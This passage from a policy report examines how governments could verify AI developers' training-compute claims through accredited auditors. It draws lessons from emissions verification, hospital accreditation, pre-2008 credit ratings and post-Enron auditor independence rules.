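Legislators could decide in advance how to treat a period without access. If inspectors were shut out of the 100,000-chip data centre for the full 90 days, its chips could have performed 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, enough to cross both the European and the Californian thresholds. The law could presume that a developer that refused access had crossed them, unless the developer proved otherwise. This would be harsh on a developer whose host government had barred the inspectors, so the law would need an exception for developers that had consented to inspection and could offer other evidence, such as their cloud provider's records.

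## How accreditation bodies approve and supervise auditors

A government that relies on private firms to check compute claims has to decide which firms to trust, but few officials can tell whether an auditor reads training logs well. In many industries, an accreditation body judges auditors' competence for the government. The government sets the rule, such as a compute threshold, and recognises the accreditation body, which approves and supervises auditing firms. The firms check developers' figures, but each developer remains responsible for its own figures.

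An accreditation body can be part of the government or a separate organization. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, is a private non-profit company that the government has appointed. In California, the state agency that will designate IVOs would itself act as the accreditation body.

### From application to withdrawal

ISO/IEC 17011, an international standard, describes how accreditation bodies should work. A firm that wanted accreditation to verify training compute would state in its application the exact scope it wanted, such as checking FLOP totals for runs on rented chips, and describe its methods, staff, owners and other business.

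The accreditation body reviews the firm's documents and sends assessors to its office. To judge competence, the assessors interview staff and read files from past audits. They could also give the firm invented logs with a known compute total and see whether it notices a missing stage of training. Laboratories routinely take similar proficiency tests, in which they all analyse the same sample. To judge impartiality, the assessors look at who owns the firm, whether it also advises the developers it audits, and how it handles pressure to keep a large client. The ISO standards require firms to manage that pressure but don't cap the share of income that can come from one client.

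Next, the assessors watch the firm carry out a real audit. This can expose a firm that has good written procedures but doesn't follow them. However, auditors probably take more care when watched, and the developer has to let another group of outsiders see its logs.

People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to grant accreditation. The certificate lists what the firm may do, so a firm approved only to check chip-hours couldn't issue accredited reports on re-running training code.

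Accreditation lasts up to five years, and assessors normally reassess the audit firm at least every two years. This may be too slow for compute, since a developer can change its chips and training methods between assessments. If a firm loses the only engineer who can read the logs, the accreditation body can suspend its accreditation or narrow its scope until the firm finds a replacement. The body can withdraw accreditation from a firm that commits fraud or doesn't correct its faults. The regulator would then have to decide which of the firm's earlier reports to check again, since they aren't necessarily false.

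### Which standard fits a compute claim

ISO/IEC 17011 applies to accreditation bodies. Auditors have to meet other standards, depending on what they check.

| Standard | Who must meet it | What it covers | Use in a compute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Approving and supervising auditors | Overseeing the firms that check compute |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examining products, installations and processes | Counting chips and checking meters on site |
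| ISO/IEC 17029 | Bodies that validate or verify claims | Testing whether a declared statement is plausible or true | Checking the FLOP total |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Auditing how a company organises and controls its AI work | Checking the counting procedure, but not the total |

ISO/IEC 17029 fits best because a compute claim is a statement that someone else has to test. The standard distinguishes validation, which means checking whether a claim about the future is plausible, from verification, which means checking whether a claim about the past is true. A European developer makes both kinds of claim because it estimates its compute before a large run and can calculate the total afterwards.

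ISO/IEC 42006 has AI in its title, so legislators might reach for it first, but it covers only the procedure.

ISO/IEC 17029 is also very general. It doesn't define a FLOP, specify whether synthetic data counts or set a limit on the errors an auditor may overlook. Each field that uses it needs a more detailed programme, and the greenhouse gas programme is the closest existing model for one covering compute.

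### Greenhouse-gas reports

Under the EU's Emissions Trading System, power stations and large factories have to surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Most of them calculate the amount instead of measuring it at the chimney:

emissions = fuel burned × emission factor × share of the carbon that burns

A power station that burns 100,000 tonnes of coal emits roughly 240,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, at about 2.4 tonnes per tonne of coal. The machine-based estimate of compute is similar, multiplying chip-hours by FLOP per chip-hour. Fuel invoices are evidence of how much coal was burned, as cloud invoices are of chip-hours. The operator's own laboratory samples are a weak point, as are a developer's own utilisation logs.

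The operator hires and pays an accredited verifier to check its emissions report each year. The verifier assesses where errors are most likely, samples the data, compares it with other records and normally visits the site. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/2067, errors generally count as material once they reach 5% of reported emissions, or 2% at sites that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. National accreditation bodies review every verifier annually. If an operator submits no satisfactory verified report, officials make their own cautious estimate of its emissions.

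A compute scheme could copy most of this, but not the 5% error limit. An operator that understates its emissions by 2% avoids paying for only that 2%, while a developer that understates its compute by 2% may avoid the law altogether. If a developer reports 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure is 5% higher, it has used 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. The permitted error would therefore have to shrink as a claim approached the threshold.

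Emissions officials also approve each operator's monitoring plan, which sets the calculation method in advance. The European Commission lets AI developers choose their own method. Requiring approval of the method before a training run would make it harder for a developer to pick whichever one gave the lower total.

### What state surveyors found in accredited hospitals

American hospitals offer some of the best evidence on whether approved private checkers do good work. To receive payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, a hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions. It can have a state agency inspect it or pay a private accreditor. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, approves the accreditors. Despite their name, hospital accreditors correspond to compute auditors, because they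 inspect hospitals directly, and CMS corresponds to the accreditation body.

CMS used to have state surveyors reinspect a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without telling the surveyors what the accreditor had found. *Medicare* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, covers a sample of 500 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor. State surveyors found serious deficiencies in 157 of these hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed the problems in 123 of the 157 (78%).

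The results were no better fifteen years later. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) covers 99 repeat surveys of general hospitals in the 2019 fiscal year. State surveyors found serious deficiencies in 48 hospitals, and accreditors had missed at least one such deficiency in 42 of them. In the 2020 fiscal year, before the pandemic stopped the surveys, accreditors had missed a serious deficiency in 18 of the 19 hospitals where state surveyors found one.

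CMS summarised these results as a "disparity rate", the share of all repeat surveys in which the accreditor had missed a serious deficiency. For hospitals in 2019, the rate was 42% (42 of 99). For home health agencies it was only 8%, because state surveyors had found serious deficiencies in just eight of the 84 agencies. Accreditors had missed them in seven of those eight, and in the same proportion of the hospitals that had serious deficiencies. GAO had warned in 2004 that the rate could mask poor performance in this way. If a regulator back-checking compute auditors divided missed false claims by all claims, the rate could also look low even when auditors missed most false claims, since most developers would presumably be honest.

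These figures probably exaggerate the accreditors' failings. A hospital's condition can change within 60 days, and the Joint Commission objected that hospitals might correct problems before state surveyors arrived. CMS also counts a survey as failed if the accreditor misses one serious problem, even if it finds others. Many of the missed problems concerned the building, including fire safety, rather than medical care. Accreditors don't check the state surveyors' work in turn, so the comparison doesn't measure how many problems state surveyors miss.

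Compute back-checks would avoid some of these difficulties. The total compute used in a finished run doesn't change between two audits, so if the developer preserves the records, a large discrepancy would be easier to blame on the first auditor.

### Comparing patients' outcomes

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) compared patient outcomes at 3,337 accredited hospitals with those at 1,063 hospitals that state agencies had reviewed. The study used about 4.2 million Medicare admissions for 15 medical and six surgical conditions, and adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals.

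| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-surveyed hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical conditions | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant, and they favoured opposite sides. The difference in medical deaths had a P value of 0.03, above the study's limit of 0.0125, which was stricter than usual because there were four main comparisons. The study also found no consistent advantage for the Joint Commission over other accreditors.

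The study was observational, so it can't show what accreditation caused. Hospitals choose who inspects them, and the two groups were very different. About 93% of state-surveyed hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34% of those accredited by the Joint Commission. Statistical adjustment can only partly correct for that. Lam and colleagues expected wealthier hospitals to choose accreditation, which would have biased the study towards finding a benefit. A result that misses a strict threshold for statistical significance also doesn't prove that there is no difference. The gap of 0.4 percentage points in medical deaths, if real, would mean one extra death for every 250 admissions.

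In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, the surgeon Carlos Pellegrini (2019) raised another objection, arguing that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. Compute audits have a more obvious measure of success, which is whether the figures are right.

Studies of hospital accreditation disagree about whether it improves care. A 2021 systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and five found none. Some of these compared hospitals that followed the standards closely with hospitals that followed them poorly, which doesn't show who should do the inspecting. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) followed hospitals over time and found no significant gains and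 a possible, unexplained rise in deaths.

Lam's comparison is the most direct evidence on the choice between public and private checkers, and it does not clearly favour either. The repeat surveys are much more like a compute audit, because two checkers examined the same place against the same federal conditions. They give a strong reason not to rely on a licence alone.

### When the supervisor checks the paperwork

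Most accreditation bodies charge the auditors they assess, so they have a conflict of interest too: withdrawing approval loses them a client. Where several accreditation bodies compete, an auditor can apply to the most lenient, and a developer can then pick that lenient auditor. Both layers of checking then fail because those being checked choose and pay their checkers.

An auditor's procedures are also easier to check than its results. CMS doesn't depend on accreditors for its income, yet for years it scored them on matters such as whether their letters were complete and their survey data accurate. Average scores on these measures ran from 85% to 99% between 2017 and 2019. CMS later acknowledged that the measures were administrative and didn't assess how well accreditors judged hospitals. Auditors can make the same mistake with the companies they inspect, as when a German certifier approved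 the quality system of a French breast-implant maker that was using industrial silicone.

Back-checks are a better test of results, but a supervisor may do too few of them. By 2004 CMS had cut its repeat surveys from 5% to about 1% of the Joint Commission's hospitals, and it did none in 2021 because of the pandemic. In 2019, a normal year, it did 88 repeat surveys of the Joint Commission's hospitals but no more than seven for each of the smaller accreditors. One of these, DNV, advertised that it had by far the lowest disparity rate in 2018. In 2020 its rate was 67% (six of nine surveys), against 38% for the Joint Commission. With only nine surveys, an accreditor whose true rate was 42% would have a result at least that bad by chance about one time in eight.

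Compute auditors would have even fewer cases. If five firms did 40 audits a year and officials back-checked four of those audits, most firms would have one back-check or none. Proficiency tests with invented logs would help, because every firm could take the same test. But the tests wouldn't show whether a firm is honest with a paying client, so officials would still need back-checks.

### Remedies

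Regulation 765/2008 prohibits competition between the European Union's national accreditation bodies. Each member state may appoint only one, which must be non-profit and may not offer the services that it accredits others to provide. An auditor normally has to apply to the body in its own country. The national bodies evaluate one another, because authorities across the EU must accept certificates from any body that has passed.

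An accreditation body with a monopoly has no need to win clients by being lenient, but it may still lack competence. If its assessors don't understand training logs, auditors can't switch to a better body. Peer accreditation bodies may also be reluctant to criticise a body that will later evaluate them. The United States has several competing accreditation bodies in many fields, so Congress or a state would have to name a single body for compute if it wanted to prevent them from competing through leniency.

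The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has concentrated on conflicts of interest. Hospital accreditors also sold advice to the hospitals they inspected, often just before an inspection, and some warned hospitals of the date, according to CMS (2026). *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), a CMS rule that takes effect in June 2027, limits paid advice and bars staff who have ties to a hospital from taking part in its inspection. An accreditor that performs unacceptably will have to submit a correction plan that the public can see.

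The same rule phases out the repeat surveys. State surveyors will instead observe accreditors during their surveys, a change that the American Hospital Association says is meant to reduce the burden on hospitals. Observation avoids the problem of conditions changing between two visits, but it removes the blind second survey that exposed the missed deficiencies, and accreditors know they are being watched. A compute regulator would have less reason to give up repeat checks, because a second auditor can review the same records of a finished run.

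### The Commission's work on evaluators

The European Commission has begun to define who is qualified to evaluate advanced AI models, but not who is qualified to check compute. At a workshop on 15 July 2026 with experts from 19 organisations, its AI Office presented a draft system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) limited the workshop to evaluators that developers hire and left out the experts the Commission appoints itself.

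The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, introduces a report on the results. Evaluators should know the relevant field and be free of managerial, financial or operational influence from the developer. Participants asked for clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence, and the AI Office says its views may still change.

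Accreditation requires more than a scoring system, because someone must also supervise the evaluators and remove bad ones. The think tank interface has urged the AI Office to set up an accreditation scheme and oversee it actively, but the office hasn't committed to doing so. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November, for a January workshop on evaluators who work inside AI companies, the office was still asking who could grade these evaluators and whether public tiers would be useful.

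American states are at a similar stage. Illinois's law on safety audits creates no licence, register or disciplinary board for the auditors, according to an opinion article in The Korea Times. Founders of an AI assurance company wrote the article and would benefit if auditing became a regulated profession, but their description of what the law lacks seems fair.

No accreditation scheme for verifying training compute appears to exist yet. The European Commission could build one on ISO/IEC 17029 and its own guidelines, which already contain many of the rules for counting compute. For claims near the threshold, it would have to replace the guidelines' 30% error margin with a much tighter one. It would also have to find assessors who know enough about training runs to judge the auditors.

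## What issuer-paid credit ratings did before the 2008 crisis

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators recognised a handful of private rating agencies, and bond issuers chose and paid the agency that rated them. By some accounts, three firms (Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch) issued about 98% of all ratings. A licensed compute auditor hired by a developer would be in a similar position to these agencies, and Scholl treats their failure as his best example of how private checking can go wrong. But this evidence is all about bonds, and fees were only one of several reasons the ratings were wrong.

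### How a mortgage security got its rating

The agencies' worst failures involved securities built from home loans. To make a residential mortgage-backed security, an investment bank pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors the right to the borrowers' payments, divided into layers called tranches. If borrowers defaulted, the lowest tranche lost money first, and the top tranche lost money only after the defaults had wiped out every tranche below it. A bank could also pool the riskier tranches of many such securities and divide that pool into new tranches, which made a collateralised debt obligation (CDO).

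*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, an April 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how these products got their ratings. The bank sent an agency data on each loan and proposed a size for each tranche. An analyst ran the data through a model that estimated likely losses and the cushion the top tranche needed against them. If the cushion was 30% of a $1 billion pool, the bank could sell the other $700 million with a rating of AAA, the highest grade. Each percentage point cut from the cushion let the bank sell another $10 million of riskier debt as AAA.

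Analysts and bankers often negotiated over these details before a committee at the agency voted on the rating. The bank could appeal, and the agency published the rating only if the issuer accepted it. S&P generally charged $40,000 to $135,000 to rate a mortgage-backed security and $30,000 to $750,000 for a CDO.

Bankers often knew roughly what rating to expect, because the agencies let them use the rating software for free, as Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, point out. If the agency still wouldn't give the desired rating, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. Until the reforms of 2010, that fee also kept the unwanted rating secret, according to Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*

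### Shopping, catering and honest error

In rating shopping, every agency gives its honest opinion and the issuer publishes the most favourable one. Because these opinions differ, published ratings will be too high on average even if no agency has lowered its standards. In rating catering, an agency lowers its standards because it fears losing the client. A rating can also be too high because the agency's model is wrong, which may have nothing to do with who pays.

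These problems need different remedies. If issuers had to disclose every agency they approached, investors could account for shopping. That disclosure would help much less with catering, since the agency's first opinion might already be too generous. Changing how agencies are paid wouldn't by itself correct a bad rating model.

Griffin and colleagues tested the first two explanations on 2,790 CDOs. AAA tranches with ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a rating from just one of them. If issuers had only been shopping, CDOs with both ratings should have been safer than those that could get only one. Issuers also seldom left an agency out. About 85% of the AAA debt that either agency rated between 1997 and 2007 had a rating from the other too.

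The researchers could compare the two agencies' assumptions for 716 of the CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates differed by an average of 30% for the probability of default and 57% for how strongly defaults would cluster. Those differences were enough to change the size of the AAA tranche by about a tenth, yet the agencies almost always gave the same final rating.

Moody's and S&P reached agreement by departing from their own models. When Moody's model produced a AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's, S&P approved a tranche about 7% larger than its own model's result. When S&P's assumptions about the loans were more generous by the same amount, Moody's approved a tranche about 3.5% larger.

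Such adjustments predicted later downgrades. If an agency had made them for good reasons, such as information that its model left out, they should have been associated with better performance. The agency that had originally considered a deal riskier also tended to downgrade it further. This is fairly strong evidence of catering, though the researchers acknowledge that their statistics only approximate how the two agencies influenced each other.

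### How far one agency departed from its model

Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, using data from one rating agency. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's model would have rated AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA. The correlation between the two was only 0.49. The agency adjusted the AAA share upwards in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points.

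The agency raised the AAA share of the weakest deals the most. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest AAA share under the model, that share averaged 42.6%, and the agency raised it to 69.4%. In the top fifth, where the share under the model was already about 85%, the agency added almost nothing. The manager's experience and protections such as insurance didn't explain the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments suffered more downgrades by July 2009.

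Griffin and Tang estimated that if the agency had followed both its model and its published default standards, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB, near the bottom of what investors consider safe. These figures come from a 2009 draft, but the version published in 2012 uses the same number of CDOs and reports the same pattern. The study shows that the agency's judgement made its ratings worse, but it can't show how much of that judgement came from the wish to keep clients.

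### When S&P began to charge issuers

Rating agencies used to earn their money from investors who subscribed to their ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. This change allows a more direct test of the fee's effect. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, so a general improvement in the economy would have affected both ratings.

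While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The higher ratings reduced the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

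This is good evidence that fees affected ratings, but higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. S&P might have been too harsh before 1974, and issuers that paid for ratings might have given it better information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports that reading, reporting that after the switch, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default relative to agencies paid by investors. The effect of fees on ratings was also small compared with what happened to mortgage securities thirty years later.

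### Fitch and the effect of competition

In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that Moody's and S&P gave higher bond ratings as Fitch grew from a minor agency into a serious rival. Their ratings also became less closely matched to the interest rates that investors demanded, and worse at predicting default. One possible reason is that a good reputation is worth less to an agency when rivals will take some of its future business anyway. The bond ratings market is a partial test of whether competition would improve the work of private AI auditors, as supporters of private auditing expect.

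However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen without it. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for such differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings. The harm from competition is therefore less certain for ordinary corporate bonds than for CDOs, where the agencies had more room for judgement.

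Who pays the competitor may also matter. Griffin and colleagues cite research by Han Xia in which S&P's corporate ratings improved in quality when Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, entered the market. Issuers couldn't press S&P for a higher rating by threatening to move their business to Egan-Jones, because it didn't work for issuers.

### What the Senate investigators found

Senate investigators had internal documents that academics lacked, and these show the pressure on analysts. In 2004 an S&P manager wrote about changing the criteria for some CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". That year S&P also lost a large Japanese deal because it demanded a cushion at least 10% larger than Moody's did, and an employee wrote that the agency needed to address the problem before future deals. In 2006 a UBS banker warned that a stricter S&P model might force his bank to use only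 Moody's and Fitch.

Banks also tried to choose which analysts rated their deals. Richard Michalek, a former Moody's analyst, testified that several banks had asked for someone else after he had examined their deals closely, and his former manager confirmed this. A senior Moody's manager admitted removing analysts from certain banks' deals, but said she did it to protect the analysts from abuse.

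In spring 2007, S&P analysts were struggling to get a UBS deal called Vertical to pass their model. A banker had refused to supply what they needed, and a senior director had written that such deals were "likely not to perform". One tranche kept failing by a hundredth of a percentage point. The next day an analyst found an error that had made the model too strict, and the tranche passed. In April S&P rated Vertical's top three tranches AAA. By 2010 all of its rated tranches had defaulted. The error may well have been real, but analysts who look for errors only when a client's deal fails will mostly find errors whose correction helps the client.

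The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that by February 2010, 93% of the AAA securities created in 2006 from subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) had fallen below investment grade, the minimum rating many institutions require. The figure for 2004 securities was 11%. Issuers paid the agencies in both years, so the fee alone can't explain the difference.

Investors also lost less than the downgrades suggest. Cumulative losses on all AAA mortgage-backed securities issued up to 2008 averaged about 2.3% by the end of 2013. An S&P spokesman told HuffPost (2011) that the downgrades reflected poor credit quality and hadn't caused it.

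Emails show motives better than statistics do, but they don't show how common those motives were. The investigators chose their examples from hundreds of thousands of documents. Griffin and Tang noted in 2009 that an earlier official review of more than two million emails had found only a few embarrassing ones. However, all the senior managers whom the senators asked about rating shopping agreed that it happened, and Moody's chief executive said in 2010 that it was still happening.

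### Bad models and dependent regulators

The agencies would have made serious mistakes even if investors had paid them. Their models relied on loan data from years when house prices were rising and badly underestimated how likely mortgages were to default together. If a CDO holds ten bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, the chance that all ten default is one in ten billion when defaults are independent, but one in ten when the bonds always default together. A former head of S&P's CDO group told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that his group had set its measure of correlation between mortgage securities at 40 out of 100, when 80 or 90 would have been closer to the truth.

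*Credit Rating Crisis (2010)* traced 64% of the downgrades of structured products in 2007 and 2008 to securities backed by first mortgages or home equity loans. That concentration is consistent with a shared mistake about housing, although catering to issuers could also have done the most damage in that market. *MBS ratings and the mortgage credit boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2009) found that ratings still helped identify riskier deals, but that the agencies' standards loosened in the years before the crisis.

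The modelling errors were not entirely innocent either. Moody's bought almost no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006, while its revenue was rising fast. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, said his analysts had developed better methods but management wouldn't pay to put them into use. S&P already rated about 92% of the market, so a more accurate model wouldn't have brought in more money.

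Regulators made the problem worse by writing ratings into law. Banks, pension funds and money market funds faced limits on holding debt rated below investment grade, so issuers needed an investment-grade rating whether or not investors believed it. In 2006, Congress put the rating agencies under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but barred the SEC from regulating their methods.

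### The reforms and the board that never opened

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. The act also required annual examinations of rating agencies and called for more disclosure, including of the ratings issuers had sought. Issuers could still choose and pay the agencies that rated them.

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senator Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, to create a board under the SEC with a majority of investor representatives. The board would have assigned an agency to produce the first rating of each structured product. The issuer would still have paid for the rating but couldn't have chosen the agency. The board could have assigned agencies at random or given more work to those with better records. In negotiations with the House, legislators replaced the plan with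 a study. The SEC published the study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but it never set up the board.

The board never opened, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, agrees that shopping inflates ratings but argues that ending issuer payment wouldn't by itself make them accurate. An agency with guaranteed work might have even less reason to buy better data, unless the board rewarded accuracy.

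Investor-paid ratings can also be biased. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which people who rated companies for investor clients leaned towards ratings that suited the client's position, though less so when the company's other investors were sophisticated. Supervision may help under either system. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, which covers government debt ratings from 2000 to 2016, suggests that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

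### What carries over to compute audits

Auditors paid by AI developers could face more pressure than the rating agencies did, because so few companies train models large enough to matter. If ten developers shared five auditing firms, the average firm would have two clients and would lose half its income from compute audits if one left. The agencies rated thousands of securities, yet Griffin and colleagues cite evidence that they gave larger issuers more generous ratings on mortgage securities.

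Investors partly saw through the ratings, since they demanded higher interest on those large issuers' deals. Defaults also exposed the worst ratings within a few years. No customer or lender loses money when a compute figure is false, so losses won't reveal the error, and the auditor has less to fear unless officials check.

But when officials do check a compute claim, they can get a much clearer answer than a check on a rating would give. A rating is a forecast, and a single default doesn't prove it was dishonest, because even safe bonds occasionally default. A FLOP count describes a finished run, so a second auditor can recalculate it if the records survive. Officials could therefore catch a lenient compute auditor by rechecking a single count, whereas economists needed hundreds of CDOs and years of defaults to find a pattern in ratings.

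Shopping for auditors would still be a danger near a threshold. Suppose a model took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold, and honest auditors' estimates have a standard error of 10%. One auditor would put the total below 10^25 about 32% of the time. If the errors are independent, a developer that hired three auditors and submitted only the lowest estimate would have a 68% chance of appearing to be under the threshold. A fairly simple remedy is to require developers to tell the regulator about each auditor before the work begins, and to require auditors to send the regulator their findings even if the developer ends the contract.

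Any catering to clients would probably show up in judgement calls, such as which utilisation rate to assume or whether some synthetic data counts. Griffin and colleagues recommend that rating agencies disclose their assumptions, data, methods, fees and discretionary choices. Compute auditors could do the same in confidence, giving the regulator the calculated total, each adjustment and the reason for it. The regulator could then repeat Griffin and Tang's test on these reports. If 84% of an audit firm's adjustments lowered its clients' totals, the regulator would have good reason to re-measure some of its cases.

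An assignment board could judge compute auditors against re-measured totals instead of waiting for defaults, but the auditors could still share an error. If they all relied on the same wrong utilisation rate for a new chip, their figures would agree and all be wrong. Someone would have to pay for better measurements, and the experience of Moody's and S&P suggests that firms with secure business may not do so.

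Legislators could easily avoid two of the rating system's mistakes. A compute law should let officials examine auditors' methods, whereas Congress forbade the SEC to regulate those of rating agencies. The law should also require auditing firms to report any request from a developer to replace a member of the audit team, so that a developer couldn't quietly have an auditor removed, as happened to Michalek.

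## Independence rules from financial auditing and how well they work

Like rating agencies, the auditing firm Arthur Andersen removed a critic from a client's work. In 2001 Carl Bass, one of its accounting specialists, objected to how the energy company Enron was accounting for some of its deals. Enron complained, and Andersen stopped him from advising on the Enron audit. Enron went bankrupt that December, and Congress responded with the most detailed American rules on auditors' independence. Several of those rules, which were written for company accounts, would work badly for compute figures.

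### From Enron to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron had used outside partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. In November 2001 it cut the profits it had reported since 1997 by about $586 million. Its auditor, Andersen, had approved the original accounts and had strong reasons to be lenient. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's building, and Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen.

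Once regulators began asking questions, Andersen employees destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had long since stopped auditing public companies. Its exit left the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) to audit most large companies.

Also in June 2002, WorldCom, a telephone company and another Andersen client, admitted misstating $3.8 billion of expenses. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next month, almost unanimously. In 2014, the European Union adopted stricter limits for the auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers.

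| Rule | Pressure it addresses | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Managers can dismiss an auditor who questions their figures | A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | The committee proposes at least two candidates and shareholders choose |
| Limits on other services | The auditor protects its consulting fees or reviews its own work | Ban on eight named kinds, including bookkeeping and valuation; the committee must approve others | Longer list of bans; fees for permitted services capped at 70% of the average audit fee over three years |
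| Partner rotation | The person in charge grows too close to the client | Lead and reviewing partners leave after five years, for five years | Key partners leave after seven years, for three years |
| Firm rotation | The firm protects a long relationship | None | Ten years, then four years away; states may allow 20 years after a public tender, or 24 with joint auditors |
| Cooling-off | Auditors hope for a job with the client, or check a former colleague's work | A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit in the previous year | A key partner waits two years before taking a senior job with the client |
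| Fee dependence | The auditor can't afford to lose one client | No fixed cap | If one client supplies over 15% of the firm's income for three years running, its audit committee must consider safeguards; if this continues, the firm may stay at most two more years |
| Public inspection | Nobody else examines the auditor's work | Yearly for firms with more than 100 listed clients, every three years for others | By national authorities, every three or six years |

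Firm rotation was the most disputed of these. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of it, but Congress left it out of the Act and ordered only a study.

### Evidence on service bans and rotation

Researchers disagreed about whether consulting fees compromised auditors' independence, even as Congress was restricting the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that fees for these services didn't make auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. Both studies compared companies that had chosen how much to buy, so neither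 is strong evidence of what a ban achieves.

Partner rotation has somewhat better support. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang found that auditors of Chinese companies demanded more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner probably expected a successor to review the work, and the successor had no earlier decisions to defend.

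The evidence on firm rotation is more mixed. Italy has required it since the 1970s, with a limit of nine years. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) found that audit firms became stricter in their last three years with a client, when they could no longer win another term. But *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found lower audit quality in a new firm's first three years, and extra costs from each change. A new firm has to learn the client's systems before it can tell what is missing, and a compute auditor would have to do the same with an unfamiliar cluster.

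### What inspectors find in auditors' files

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register, inspect and discipline auditors. The PCAOB is a private non-profit body, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. Public companies provide most of its funding through a compulsory fee based on their size, so the auditors it inspects can't withhold that money.

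Inspection seems to improve audits. Some foreign governments, including China's, long refused to let the board's inspectors in, so only some auditors of companies listed in the United States were open to inspection. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared the two groups and found that auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in clients' controls and gave more warnings that clients might fail. The groups worked in different countries, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

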